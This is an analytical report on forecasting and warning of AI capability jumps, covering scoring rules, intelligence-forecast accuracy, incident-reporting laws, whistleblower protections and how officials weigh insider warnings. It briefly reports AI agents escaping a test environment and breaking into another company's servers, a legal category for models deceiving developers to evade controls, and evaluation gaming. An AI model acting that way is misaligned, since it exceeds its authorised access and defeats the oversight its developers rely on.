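A forecaster can have a good average score and still miss the one event that mattered. Suppose two forecasters estimate, every month for 100 months, the chance of a serious AI attack on hospitals, and one attack occurs. The first says 2% every month. The second says 10% in the quiet months and 60% in the month of the attack. The first forecaster's average score is 0.0100 and the second's is 0.0115, and since lower is better, the first ranks higher. But an official who acts whenever the probability reaches 30% would have acted only in the month of the attack if they followed the second forecaster, and never if they followed the first.

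The second forecaster scored worse because of 99 small errors in months when nothing happened. The Brier score treats those errors as comparable to the failure to warn, but a hospital would care more about the failure to warn. People who rely on forecasts for warning should therefore also check what each forecaster said before the rare events, although there will be few cases to check.

### Lead time and false alarms

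An alert from an indicator list usually comes without a probability, so the Brier score doesn't apply. The natural measures are how many real threats the list missed, how much lead time it gave for those it caught, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of periods without a real threat in which it raised an alert.

A low false-alarm rate can still mean that most alarms are false. Suppose a jump follows 2% of months, and the list raises an alert in 90% of those months and in 5% of the others. Over 1,000 months, it would produce 18 correct alerts and 49 false ones. Only 27% of alerts would be correct, though the list would miss only one jump in ten. Officials who remember mainly the false alarms might think the list useless, even though an alert raises the probability of a jump from 2% to 27%.

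Analysts could keep this record by writing down when and why they raised each alert, and when they lowered it. The record would take a long time to become informative because large jumps are rare, whereas a forecaster who answers fifty questions a year has a usable record much sooner.

### How accurate intelligence forecasts have been

Intelligence agencies seldom score their own forecasts, but one Canadian unit's forecasts did very well when researchers checked them. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Experts from outside the unit then coded the outcomes.

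The analysts' average Brier score was 0.074. Someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that occurred, would have scored 0.240. If a forecast above 50% counts as a "yes", the analysts were right 94% of the time.

One reason for caution is that Barnes had worked at the Canadian secretariat that made the forecasts (Yirka, 2014, *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*). Another is that about a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague for a clear verdict, though the score stayed below 0.10 when Mandel and Barnes included these with partial credit. The period also covers the start of the Arab Spring, which few regional experts expected, and an average over 1,514 forecasts can't show whether this unit expected it.

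The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult and important questions. They could tell likely events from unlikely ones well enough to justify more extreme probabilities than they gave. When Mandel and Barnes adjusted the forecasts, for instance by treating 75% as 90% and 25% as 10%, the typical gap between stated and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They warn other organisations to study their own errors before copying the adjustment.

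Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extended the work to 3,622 forecasts. They could score 2,013 of these after translating words such as "likely" into numbers, and again found that the forecasts were very accurate but underconfident. The analysts did as well on the authoritative "key judgments" as on the rest, which is evidence against the suspicion that they had chosen easy topics.

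The best-known test of outsiders is a tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that five university groups could use any mix of methods, and the lowest Brier score won. The Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers, beat the other groups two years in a row. Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 of the project's participants on 199 events.

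The project randomly assigned people to different kinds of training and to work alone or in teams of about 15. Training in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy, and so did teamwork. Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds* puts the advantage of teams at roughly 10%. Individual skill was surprisingly consistent over the two years, so luck doesn't explain all the differences in accuracy. The better forecasters spent longer on a question and revised their answers more often. An indicator list might encourage such revision by drawing forecasters' attention to new evidence, though the tournament didn't test that.

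These results come mostly from political questions that resolved within about a year. Sarma and colleagues report that in the AI benchmark forecasts Steinhardt organised, machine-learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. A good record on elections and wars is therefore only a limited reason to trust someone's AI forecasts.

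### Whether structured techniques improve judgement

The evidence is much thinner for indicator lists and other structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods meant to reduce bias. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* (Coulthart, 2015) explains that American law has required analysts to use such techniques since 2004. Coulthart calls his evaluation of 12 core techniques a modest attempt. It included an experiment with 21 graduate students, which supported the idea that weighing evidence matters more than searching for evidence against a hypothesis. That sample is too small to settle the question, but if the finding holds up, analysts should spend more effort on likelihood ratios than on checking off indicators.

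Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, piloted an evaluation based on interviews with analysts and a qualitative review. This can show whether analysts find a technique useful, but it can't reliably show whether the technique makes them more accurate. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that agencies adopted their methods on the authority of respected insiders without testing them, and that some of these methods may make analysis worse. They offer this as a hypothesis rather than a finding.

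*A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* reports that experts predicted decisions in conflicts correctly 46% of the time with structured analogy, compared with 32% without it. The method is a fixed procedure for choosing past cases and rating their similarity to the current conflict. The test covered only eight conflicts and did not use an indicator list.

None of these results shows that analysts with an indicator list warn earlier, miss fewer threats or raise fewer false alarms than equally informed analysts without one. There seems to be no controlled test of this, even for war, and AI doesn't yet have enough history for one. Kimmelman (2017) defends the method on other grounds in *Indications and Warning Methodology for Strategic Intelligence*, saying that warning work puts seemingly unrelated events in context and that no other branch of intelligence routinely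 monitors the whole world. That is a reasonable case for paying people to keep watch, but it doesn't establish how much the list helps them.

### The cyber jump of spring 2026

A forecaster could have predicted the spring 2026 jump in cyber capability, but would probably have expected it later. Projected from mid-2025, AISI's cyber horizon would have reached eight hours around mid-2027 at its earlier doubling time, and around September 2026 at its later one. But Claude Mythos Preview passed all of AISI's longest tasks that spring, about five months ahead of the faster projection and more than a year ahead of the slower one.

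These trends still gave useful strategic warning. They were a good reason to start replacing old software in 2025, though anyone who treated the date as a deadline would have been caught unprepared. A careful forecaster would have allowed for a break in the trend, perhaps by giving a 15% chance that a model would pass all of these tasks by May. That forecast would have scored a poor 0.72, but a single result can't show whether 15% was a sensible estimate.

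An indicator list would have done little to correct the date, but testers could have used it to know which result to look for and whom to call when they saw it. RAND's list, from early 2026, includes hacking among the sensitive capabilities to monitor, and describes models at the time as having broad knowledge but limited ability to carry out complex operations by themselves. That description was out of date for cyber security within months, so the list would have been useful only if somebody kept revising it.

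### The July break-in

An indicator list gave better warning of the July incident than capability trends did. IST's framework had listed unauthorised resource acquisition, including reaching forbidden networks, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A forecaster might have inferred from the trend in cyber capabilities that the agents had the skill, but could not have inferred that they would use it on a company outside the test.

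IST's list gave more reason to expect the break-in mostly because of what IST included, rather than because lists work better in general. RAND's list covers reasoning, automation of AI research, economic effects, spending on computing and sensitive capabilities. It doesn't include agents exceeding their authority, so someone using it would have had no more reason to expect the break-in than someone following a trend.

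IST also gave no probability or date. At least one of seven broad behaviours will probably happen eventually, and readers can't tell from the list whether its writers expected a break-in in 2026 or in 2036. If they had given a 40% chance of one in 2026, their Brier score would have been 0.36, compared with 0.90 for a sceptic who had said 5% (lower is better).

### What insiders knew

Before the spring jump, Anthropic's staff could see Mythos Preview's test results, which were not in any public trend or indicator list. Those results would have corrected an outsider's forecast of when the jump would come.

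Insiders did less well in the July case. OpenAI's staff presumably knew how the test environment was cut off from the internet and which runs nobody was monitoring, but they still learned of the break-in only after it was over. Knowing how the environment was isolated and which runs were unmonitored would have raised a forecaster's estimate of a break-out, but neither the forecasts nor the indicator-based warnings included this information.

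### Forecasting the indicators

The two methods combine well, because an indicator can become a forecasting question. For example, the ministry's indicator about simulated network attacks could become "Will AISI report, by 30 June 2027, that a model has completed a full simulated network attack in at least five of ten attempts?" Anyone can later score the forecasters' answers.

Forecasting when each indicator will appear gives the list some of the track record it lacks. It also shows which indicators should surprise people if they appear. If forecasters gave an indicator a 90% chance of appearing by June and it appears in May, the ministry has learned little. If they gave it a 5% chance, the ministry's plans may be based on a mistaken view of how fast AI is progressing.

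Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, partly because nobody can build a track record on a single distant event. They also note that different phrasings of AI timeline questions have moved median answers by decades, so questions need careful wording. The question in the example above should also specify how many tokens the model may use.

Forecasts on the indicators still don't show how much each one matters. For that, forecasters need conditional questions, which ask for the probability of one event if another happens. The ministry could ask for three numbers:

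- The chance that the indicator appears by June: 30%
- The chance of a hospital attack by the end of next year if it appears: 20%
- The chance of an attack if it doesn't appear: 4%

These estimates imply an overall chance of attack of 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 4%, or 8.8%. Seeing the indicator would raise the forecast to 20%, and not seeing it would lower the forecast to 4%. The ministry can calculate the likelihood ratio, about 2.6, from these numbers without asking anyone to estimate it directly.

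A ministry can use the same numbers to decide what to monitor. Learning whether this indicator has appeared would move the forecast by 6.7 percentage points on average. Suppose a more dramatic indicator has only a 2% chance of appearing, and the chance of an attack would be 50% if it appeared and 8% if it didn't. Learning whether it has appeared would move the forecast by only 1.6 points on average, because it will almost certainly not appear. A ministry that can watch only one indicator should usually choose the first, unless the second would give it time to prevent the attack.

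Conditional forecasts are harder to score because nobody can check the 20% if the indicator never appears. Mandel and Barnes found that 15% of the judgements in their Canadian reports had the form "if X, then Y", and they left those out of their scoring. The good record of intelligence forecasts therefore doesn't cover conditional forecasts, the kind this method needs most.

### Why decision-makers underuse forecasts

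Sarma and colleagues say that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because a forecast doesn't show how their decisions would affect the outcome. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given policy would change that figure. They also say planning based on forecasts rarely happens unless senior officials organise it. They state both points from experience and didn't measure how often officials use forecasts.

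The Canadian case suggests another obstacle, since the analysts' numbers appeared in internal versions of their reports but not in the finished ones. Vague wording also causes trouble for researchers. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* criticises a study in which readers had to estimate the probabilities that written reports implied. Their estimates closely tracked their own forecasts, so the study may have measured the readers' opinions more than the reports' accuracy.

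RAND's remedy is to ask conditional questions about policy, such as how a capability's expected path would change under different investments or diplomatic strategies. These are more useful to an official than questions about indicators, but they are easier to misread. Suppose forecasters give a 12% chance of a hospital attack if the government funds new defences and 7% if it doesn't. The first figure may be higher because a government is more likely to fund defences after it has seen something alarming, not because defences cause attacks. Whoever asks the question should therefore tell forecasters to assume that the funding decision reveals nothing new about the threat. Where money is short, choosing by lottery which hospitals get defences first would provide better evidence of their effect than any forecast.

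Sarma and colleagues are also wary of using indicators as trip wires for a fixed response. AI systems have already passed milestones that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy, and the right response depends on circumstances that are hard to foresee. This is hard to reconcile with INSA's advice to tie each warning level to a response. Whether to commit in advance probably depends mostly on how burdensome the response is. A ministry can promise to telephone every hospital when a model passes the network test, because a false alarm would waste only an afternoon. For a step as disruptive as disconnecting equipment, it can promise only to meet within a day to decide.

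## Getting a warning from the laboratory to government

Before a ministry can alert hospitals, somebody has to tell it what a new model can do. The people who know first usually work for the company that built the model. They can tell government through the company or without it, but no route gives officials everything they would want to know.

### What companies choose to tell

A private briefing is the fastest route, because a company can describe an unreleased model to a minister on the day the results come in. It can also include details that would be dangerous to publish. But the company chooses the official, the results and the timing, and other agencies may never hear what it said. An official without technical staff has to take most of the briefing on trust. Warnings from others who have used the model can help. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) mentions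 that some of the warnings about Mythos came from other companies with early access.

System cards are public, but companies usually publish them when they release the model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments no later than release, and a system card can serve as that summary. The company may remove details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The company need not publish a card for a model that only its own staff use. A card therefore gives late warning about the model it describes, though it may be early enough to warn of what rivals will soon release.

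Government testing before release gives officials results that the company did not produce. AISI does this testing in Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does it in the United States. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for American developers to share models before release. Leicht and Phillips-Robins call CAISI the US government's deepest source of AI expertise, but they doubt that government or private testers are ready to test models at scale. They also point out that some of the worst risks may come from models used inside a company, and testing before public release can miss these risks.

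### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two thresholds. New York's governor signed the final version in March 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares it with SB 53. The EU's AI Act has its own rules for general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains them in more detail.

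| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
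| Reports without an incident | Summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same, every three months | Notice of very large models; a risk report at release under the code |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That report goes to whichever authority can deal with the incident, such as the police.

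These duties mostly concern harm that has already happened. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
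- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The July break-in at Hugging Face probably fits none of these categories. Nobody reported deaths or damage on that scale, and the last category would depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely escaped its notice. The deadline runs from the day the company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly has longer to report. If the break-in had counted, OpenAI would have had until 3 August, because it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended.

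A jump in ability is not an incident under either law. If a model suddenly learns to break into hardened networks, California officials may first learn of it from the company's next summary of risks from internal use. Suppose the ability doubles every four months and the company finishes its assessment the day after sending a summary. When the next summary arrives about three months later, the ability will have grown by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7. SB 53 lets state officials pass incident reports to the federal government, but it doesn't expressly let them share these summaries, which are the reports most likely to describe a jump before it does harm.

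The EU hears about some models earlier. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 operations in training, a tenth of the American threshold. This notice can arrive before training ends, but it covers the amount of computation rather than what the model can do. The code's deadlines for reporting incidents are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A break-in like July's looks closer to the five-day category than to anything on California's list.

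The United States has no comparable federal duty. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". It would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws and to expand incident reporting. Democrats take control of both houses in January, so her version may matter more than the current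 one.

### Which employees the law protects

An employee can go to government without the company's permission, and can bring a test log that the company left out of its briefing. The company may be allowed to punish them for this, depending on their job, where they work and what they report.

SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, their own managers or colleagues with the power to fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's AI rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on the company's response.

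A product engineer who happens to see a model leave its test environment is probably outside this group. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a breach of the law, but a dangerous model may not involve one. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff.

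The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide who report concerns to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their managers. A worker who won a case would get their job back with double back pay, and workers could not waive these rights in an employment contract.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider it the strongest proposal because it covers substantial and specific dangers that are not yet illegal and fall short of California's catastrophic level. Its wording is a little narrower than that suggests, because it protects reports of a company's *failure to respond appropriately* to such a danger. An employee who told Congress about a capability jump that the company was handling well might have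 trouble relying on it, even though government would want to hear that warning.

Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly identical text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither passes before this Congress ends in January, supporters will have to reintroduce the proposal.

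Even under a good law, an employee dismissed after giving a warning must show that the two are connected. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 deals with this problem by shifting the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that the warning probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

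### Why staff went public in 2024

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws didn't cover many of the risks they feared, because the laws protected people who reported crimes and those risks were legal. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after those routes had failed.

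One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and risked losing nearly $2 million in equity because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

Anyone can read an open letter, including officials the company would never have briefed. But the signatories were still bound by confidentiality, so they described general risks and gave no test results that an official could check. Some of the 2026 letters have the same weakness.

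Staff had raised similar concerns in private. The State Department had commissioned a report from the company Gladstone AI, which spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. TIME reported in March 2024 that one employee had described a lax approach to safety, and that another thought their laboratory's containment measures were inadequate. Many believed they would lose influence over later decisions if they went public. Gladstone passed these concerns on without naming the people or their companies, which protected the staff but left officials unable to question them or work out which laboratory had the problem. People with serious worries were presumably more willing to talk to Gladstone, so the report is better evidence that such worries existed than of how common they were.

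Gladstone also warned against relying on evaluations, and cited a person with direct knowledge of one laboratory's practices who judged that the laboratory was gaming them.

Resigning frees a person to speak more openly, though confidentiality agreements may still apply. William Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024 and testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* quotes him on security gaps that would have let employees steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. This claim was specific enough that senators could have asked OpenAI about it. But someone who resigns also loses access. If time horizons double every four months, the latest models a former employee knew about will, seven months after they leave, have less than a third of the current time horizon.

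### What stops a warning

Confidentiality agreements keep some employees from sending warnings. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* refers to the "chilling effect" of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements. An agreement can have this effect even if a court would refuse to enforce it, because few employees want to test it in court.

When companies protect trade secrets, they more often withhold the evidence for a warning than the warning itself. Anthropic's redactions had this effect on METR's assessment. A company can partly solve this by letting a government tester see the full results in confidence and say publicly whether the results support the warning.

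Classification can keep a warning that has reached government from the people who need to act on it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect that if civilian agencies lack the capacity to respond, intelligence agencies and the military will take over, and say that both lean towards secrecy. A hospital's network manager has no security clearance, so whoever classifies the details of an attack should also write an unclassified version that tells hospitals what to fix.

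Executives may fear that warning the government will get their model banned. In June 2026 the US administration barred access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that after this precedent, executives who found dangerous biological abilities in their next model might hesitate to approach the administration.

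A company may keep quiet about a dangerous ability because it fears that telling government will lead to a ban. Suppose a month's ban would cost the company $500 million and keeping quiet would bring, at worst, a $1 million fine. Silence is then cheaper if telling government has more than a 1 in 500 chance of causing a ban. These figures are invented, and they leave out lawsuits, lost customers and the anger of officials who find out later. OpenAI announced in August, only weeks after the restrictions ended, that Astra might have reached its Critical level, so this fear doesn't always prevent disclosure. But a company has less to gain from hiding an ability it expects others to discover soon, and a dangerous biological skill might stay hidden for longer than a hacking skill. Government could reduce the fear by saying in advance what it will do with a report.

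### What readers understand by "likely"

A warning can get past all of this and still fail because people interpret its wording differently. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to write it, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant a chance of about 65%, and that a State Department official had taken it to mean much less. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

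US intelligence agencies now have an official scale for probability words, on which "likely" means 55% to 80% and "unlikely" means 20% to 45%. In *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested it on 924 people. When readers weren't shown the scale, their interpretations matched it 32% of the time. Putting the numbers in brackets after each phrase raised this to 66%, while a table that readers could click on made little difference. Budescu and colleagues (2014) had tested the wording of climate reports in 24 countries and found a similar benefit from putting numbers in the text.

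Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found that national security professionals who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky action and more interested in gathering further information. Some analysts worry about the opposite effect, that numbers sound too certain and will push officials into rash decisions. But numbers did make people more overconfident when they had to produce the estimates themselves, especially if they were bad at it. An insider should therefore probably give officials a number, but have a colleague challenge it first.

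### Writing a warning that an official can use

Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, argue that studies of failed conflict prevention put too much blame on political will and too little on the warnings themselves. They advise people who warn governments to work out who the most relevant recipients are, build relationships with them, and fit the content and timing to them. A usable warning of a capability jump needs six things:

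1. A claim about a defined event, with a date.
2. A probability in numbers.
3. The evidence, and the name of someone outside the company who can check it.
4. The time left before the event, and how long a response would take.
5. The action the writer wants, and from whom.
6. A result that would show the warning to be wrong.

Saunders told senators it was plausible that someone could build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at roughly human level, in as little as three years. One senator could have taken that as a 5% chance and another as 50%, and neither would have known what to check. Hearings reward broad statements, but private memos are often no better. Here is an invented one from a laboratory to a health ministry:

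> Our next model shows very concerning cyber capabilities. Such models could likely pose a serious risk to critical infrastructure soon, and we urge government to act before it is too late.

The same laboratory could have written:

> We think there is a 35% chance that by 30 June 2027 criminals with little hacking skill will use an AI model to shut down a hospital's patient records. We ask you to have AISI repeat our test this week and, if it confirms our result, to tell hospitals to install overdue updates and disconnect their backups from their main networks. We estimate that hospitals would need eight weeks to do this. Our unreleased model took over a simulated hospital network with no defenders in nine of ten attempts, compared with one in ten for our previous model. We think there is a 70% chance that a model this capable will be publicly available by 30 June 2027, and a 50% chance that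 criminals would then get round its safeguards and use it to shut down a hospital's records. Two of our five reviewers think the 50% figure is too high, and we attach their reasons. We plan to release the model in ten weeks. If it fails more than half the time against a network with normal defences, we will lower our 35% estimate to below 10% and tell you the same day.

The official now knows what to do this week, and that there are ten weeks to do eight weeks of work. Someone who disagrees can dispute the 70% or the 50% separately. The request for action goes in the first paragraph because, as Grabo warned, the official may not read the second. Meyer and Otto advise organisations to concentrate on good reporting if they can't give credible advice on what to do. So a laboratory that knows nothing about hospital backups should ask for the test and leave the rest to the ministry.

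The rewrite also reveals a mistake in the original memo, which described a 35% chance as "likely". On the American intelligence scale, 35% is "unlikely". The writer may have chosen "likely" because "unlikely" would have sounded like a reason to do nothing. By giving the number, the laboratory can be honest about the odds and still ask for the updates.

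## Why officials discount warnings from insiders

An official can understand every number in the laboratory's revised memo and still not believe it. Discounting a warning means giving it less weight because of who gives it or because believing it would have unwelcome consequences. This may be sound reasoning or a mistake. One way to tell is to check whether the reason for discounting changes a number in Bayes' rule, and if so which one.

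### How far one source can move an official

Suppose an official puts the chance of a danger at 10% before hearing from anyone. In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 100. A source that warns in 90% of the real cases and 30% of the 900 harmless ones would give 90 correct warnings and 270 false ones. Only a quarter of its warnings would be correct, so hearing one would raise the official's estimate from 10% to 25%. If the source warned in only 10% of the harmless cases, it would give 90 correct warnings and 90 false ones, and hearing one would raise the estimate to 50%.

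| How often the source warns when there is no danger | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 3% | 77% | 1.1% |

Making the source better at spotting real dangers would help much less. If it caught every danger but still warned in 30% of harmless cases, a warning would raise the estimated probability of danger only to 27%. Most good reasons for discounting insiders therefore concern how often they would warn if nothing were wrong.

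### What a laboratory gains from being believed

When a company warns that its next model is alarmingly capable, it also advertises the model. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors, who presumably pay more for a company whose models seem powerful. Safety rules can also help a large laboratory, because small rivals have more trouble paying for the audits. An official should ignore warnings from a company that would issue them 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real, as the table's first row shows.

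But a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. In the late 1880s Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, campaigned to convince Americans that his rival George Westinghouse's alternating current was deadly. Alternating current was in fact killing people in New York, so anyone who dismissed his warning because of his commercial motive would have missed a real danger. He did overstate that danger, though, and alternating current now supplies most homes.

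Laboratories also have reasons to keep quiet, since a warning can lead to a ban like the ones of June 2026. If fear of a ban made a laboratory warn in only 30% of dangerous cases and 3% of harmless ones, a warning would raise an official's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to 53%, while silence would lower it only to 7%. The official should then give the laboratory's warnings more weight and be less reassured by its silence.

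Which motive is stronger depends on the claim. Predicting superhuman AI within a few years probably helps a company raise money, while admitting that its agents broke into someone else's servers mostly exposes it to lawsuits.

Reputation can also restrain a source with something to sell. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) found in laboratory experiments that advisers who could benefit from giving biased advice showed little self-serving bias when they built up reputations and the people they advised used that information. In earlier one-off experiments, simply disclosing the conflict of interest had made advice worse. AI laboratories deal with governments repeatedly, so a false claim about a current model could damage their reputations once a government tester checked it. Reputation restrains claims about 2030 much less, because an executive will have raised the money long before anyone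 can check the prediction.

### GPT-2 and other false alarms

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because it feared disinformation and other misuse. It released increasingly large versions over the following months and the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have cited GPT-2 ever since as proof that AI laboratories raise false alarms.

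OpenAI delayed releasing a model while it studied a possible harm. It had not predicted a catastrophe, and a precaution isn't mistaken merely because the harm never comes. Still, insiders said the model might be too risky to release, and little happened when they released it. An official should count that as a false alarm and raise their estimate of how often laboratories give false alarms.

The adjustment should be small. Suppose the official's 30% false-alarm rate comes from ten harmless models, three of which came with a warning. One more false alarm raises the rate to four in eleven, or 36%, and lowers the probability of danger the official should assign after the next warning from 25% to 22%. A 2019 judgement about disinformation should count for even less against a 2026 test result about hacking. The official should also count the harmless models that came without a warning, which are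 much easier to forget.

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found in four studies that people form opinions of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. Richard Betts, an American scholar of intelligence, gives a military example in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). Israel's commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when Egypt and Syria did attack. After May passed without a war, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility in arguments with intelligence officers, and in October, when he was right, he could not persuade his colleagues.

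Some warnings look like false alarms because they worked. Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim's point that if analysts predict an attack and the enemy cancels it because the surprise is lost, the prediction looks wrong. Similarly, if a laboratory holds back a model until software makers have fixed the flaws the model found, nobody sees the attacks that would have followed an earlier release.

Betts also repeats a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year colleagues told him war was coming, he denied it, and he was wrong only twice, in 1914 and 1939. That is an excellent record if every year counts equally, but his forecasts would have been useless in those two years.

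Most research on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings is about weather, and its results conflict. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas where different shares of warnings were false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) used interviews with people within a month of severe weather. A county's actual false-alarm rate predicted whether people took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were.

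*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that the actual false-alarm rate in the south-eastern United States didn't predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were even somewhat more likely to shelter. However, more false alarms moderately reduced compliance in a controlled experiment described in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Participants deciding whether to salt roads before a possible freeze followed advice less when 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 29 of 45 were.

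These studies apply only loosely to AI. Forecasters issue tornado warnings often, and about three-quarters of them were false in the five years before Trainor and colleagues wrote, so residents get plenty of practice judging them. An official receives few warnings about AI, each concerning a different model, and may wait years to learn whether one was right. Elazar's situation seems closer to this, though it is a single case. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open to reduce scepticism, and this remedy from the weather research probably does apply to AI. For a laboratory, it would mean publishing what it got wrong in 2019 before asking officials to believe its current warnings.

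### Why ten colleagues are not ten sources

People who expect little from AI are presumably less likely to join an AI company, and those who join work among colleagues who expect a great deal. Insiders may therefore overrate what they are building and reinforce one another's mistakes. Anthropic's staff made a similar mistake when they guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

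Suppose ten colleagues sign a warning, and a warning from any one of them would triple an official's odds that the danger is real. If their judgments were independent, the ten signatures would multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049, and raise the official's belief from 10% to 99.98%. But suppose all ten rely on the same test, which is positive in 90% of dangerous cases and 30% of harmless ones, and all sign whenever it is positive. They would then issue the joint warning in 30% of harmless cases, as often as one of them would alone, so the official's belief should rise only to 25%.

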